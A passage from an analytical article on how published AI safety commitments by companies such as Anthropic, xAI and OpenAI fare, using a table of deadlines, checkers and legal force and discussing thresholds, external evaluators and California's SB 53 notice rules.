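| Anthropic: pause if safety falls behind, 2023 | Thresholds it set itself | None at first | No | Replaced in 2026 |
| xAI: final safety framework, 2025 | Three months | None | No | About three months late |
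| OpenAI: extra nonprofit director, 2025 | One year | Attorney General | Yes | Met early |
| OpenAI: risk tiers, 2026 | Every new model | Attorney General | Yes | None published for three releases, according to the Midas Project |
| OpenAI: employee-like access, 2026 | None | The evaluators | No | Partly delivered |

Seven cases can't prove much, and appointing someone is far easier than making a model safe. Still, the cases suggest that a deadline helps even without a law behind it. xAI missed its deadline, but the deadline made the delay obvious, and the company did finish. Google set no test for its weapons pledge and named nobody to apply one, so it could drop the pledge at any time.

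Thresholds help if the company has to act when a model reaches them. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its framework, which it had never used before. The company says that level calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI had a commercial reason to give a lower rating, so the threshold seems to have had some effect. It had also promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but outsiders would need access to its records to confirm whether work stopped. The Trump administration reviewed Astra before release under a voluntary scheme whose terms it does not plan to publish, so the public can't rely on that review for confirmation.

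A named checker is most useful when it can report the limits on what it was able to check. Transluce will list what it asked OpenAI for and what OpenAI refused, which makes it much harder for OpenAI to back out of its commitments unnoticed. Advance notice of changes would also help, because staff and customers could object before a company weakened its published commitments. SB 53 requires companies to give notice and explain their reasons only after a change, within 30 days.

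Legal force strengthens published commitments most when a regulator is willing to use it. A regulator could start with the missing risk tiers, which would take little effort to pursue. OpenAI could either publish the tiers or remove them from the next version of its framework, in which case it will have to tell the public why.
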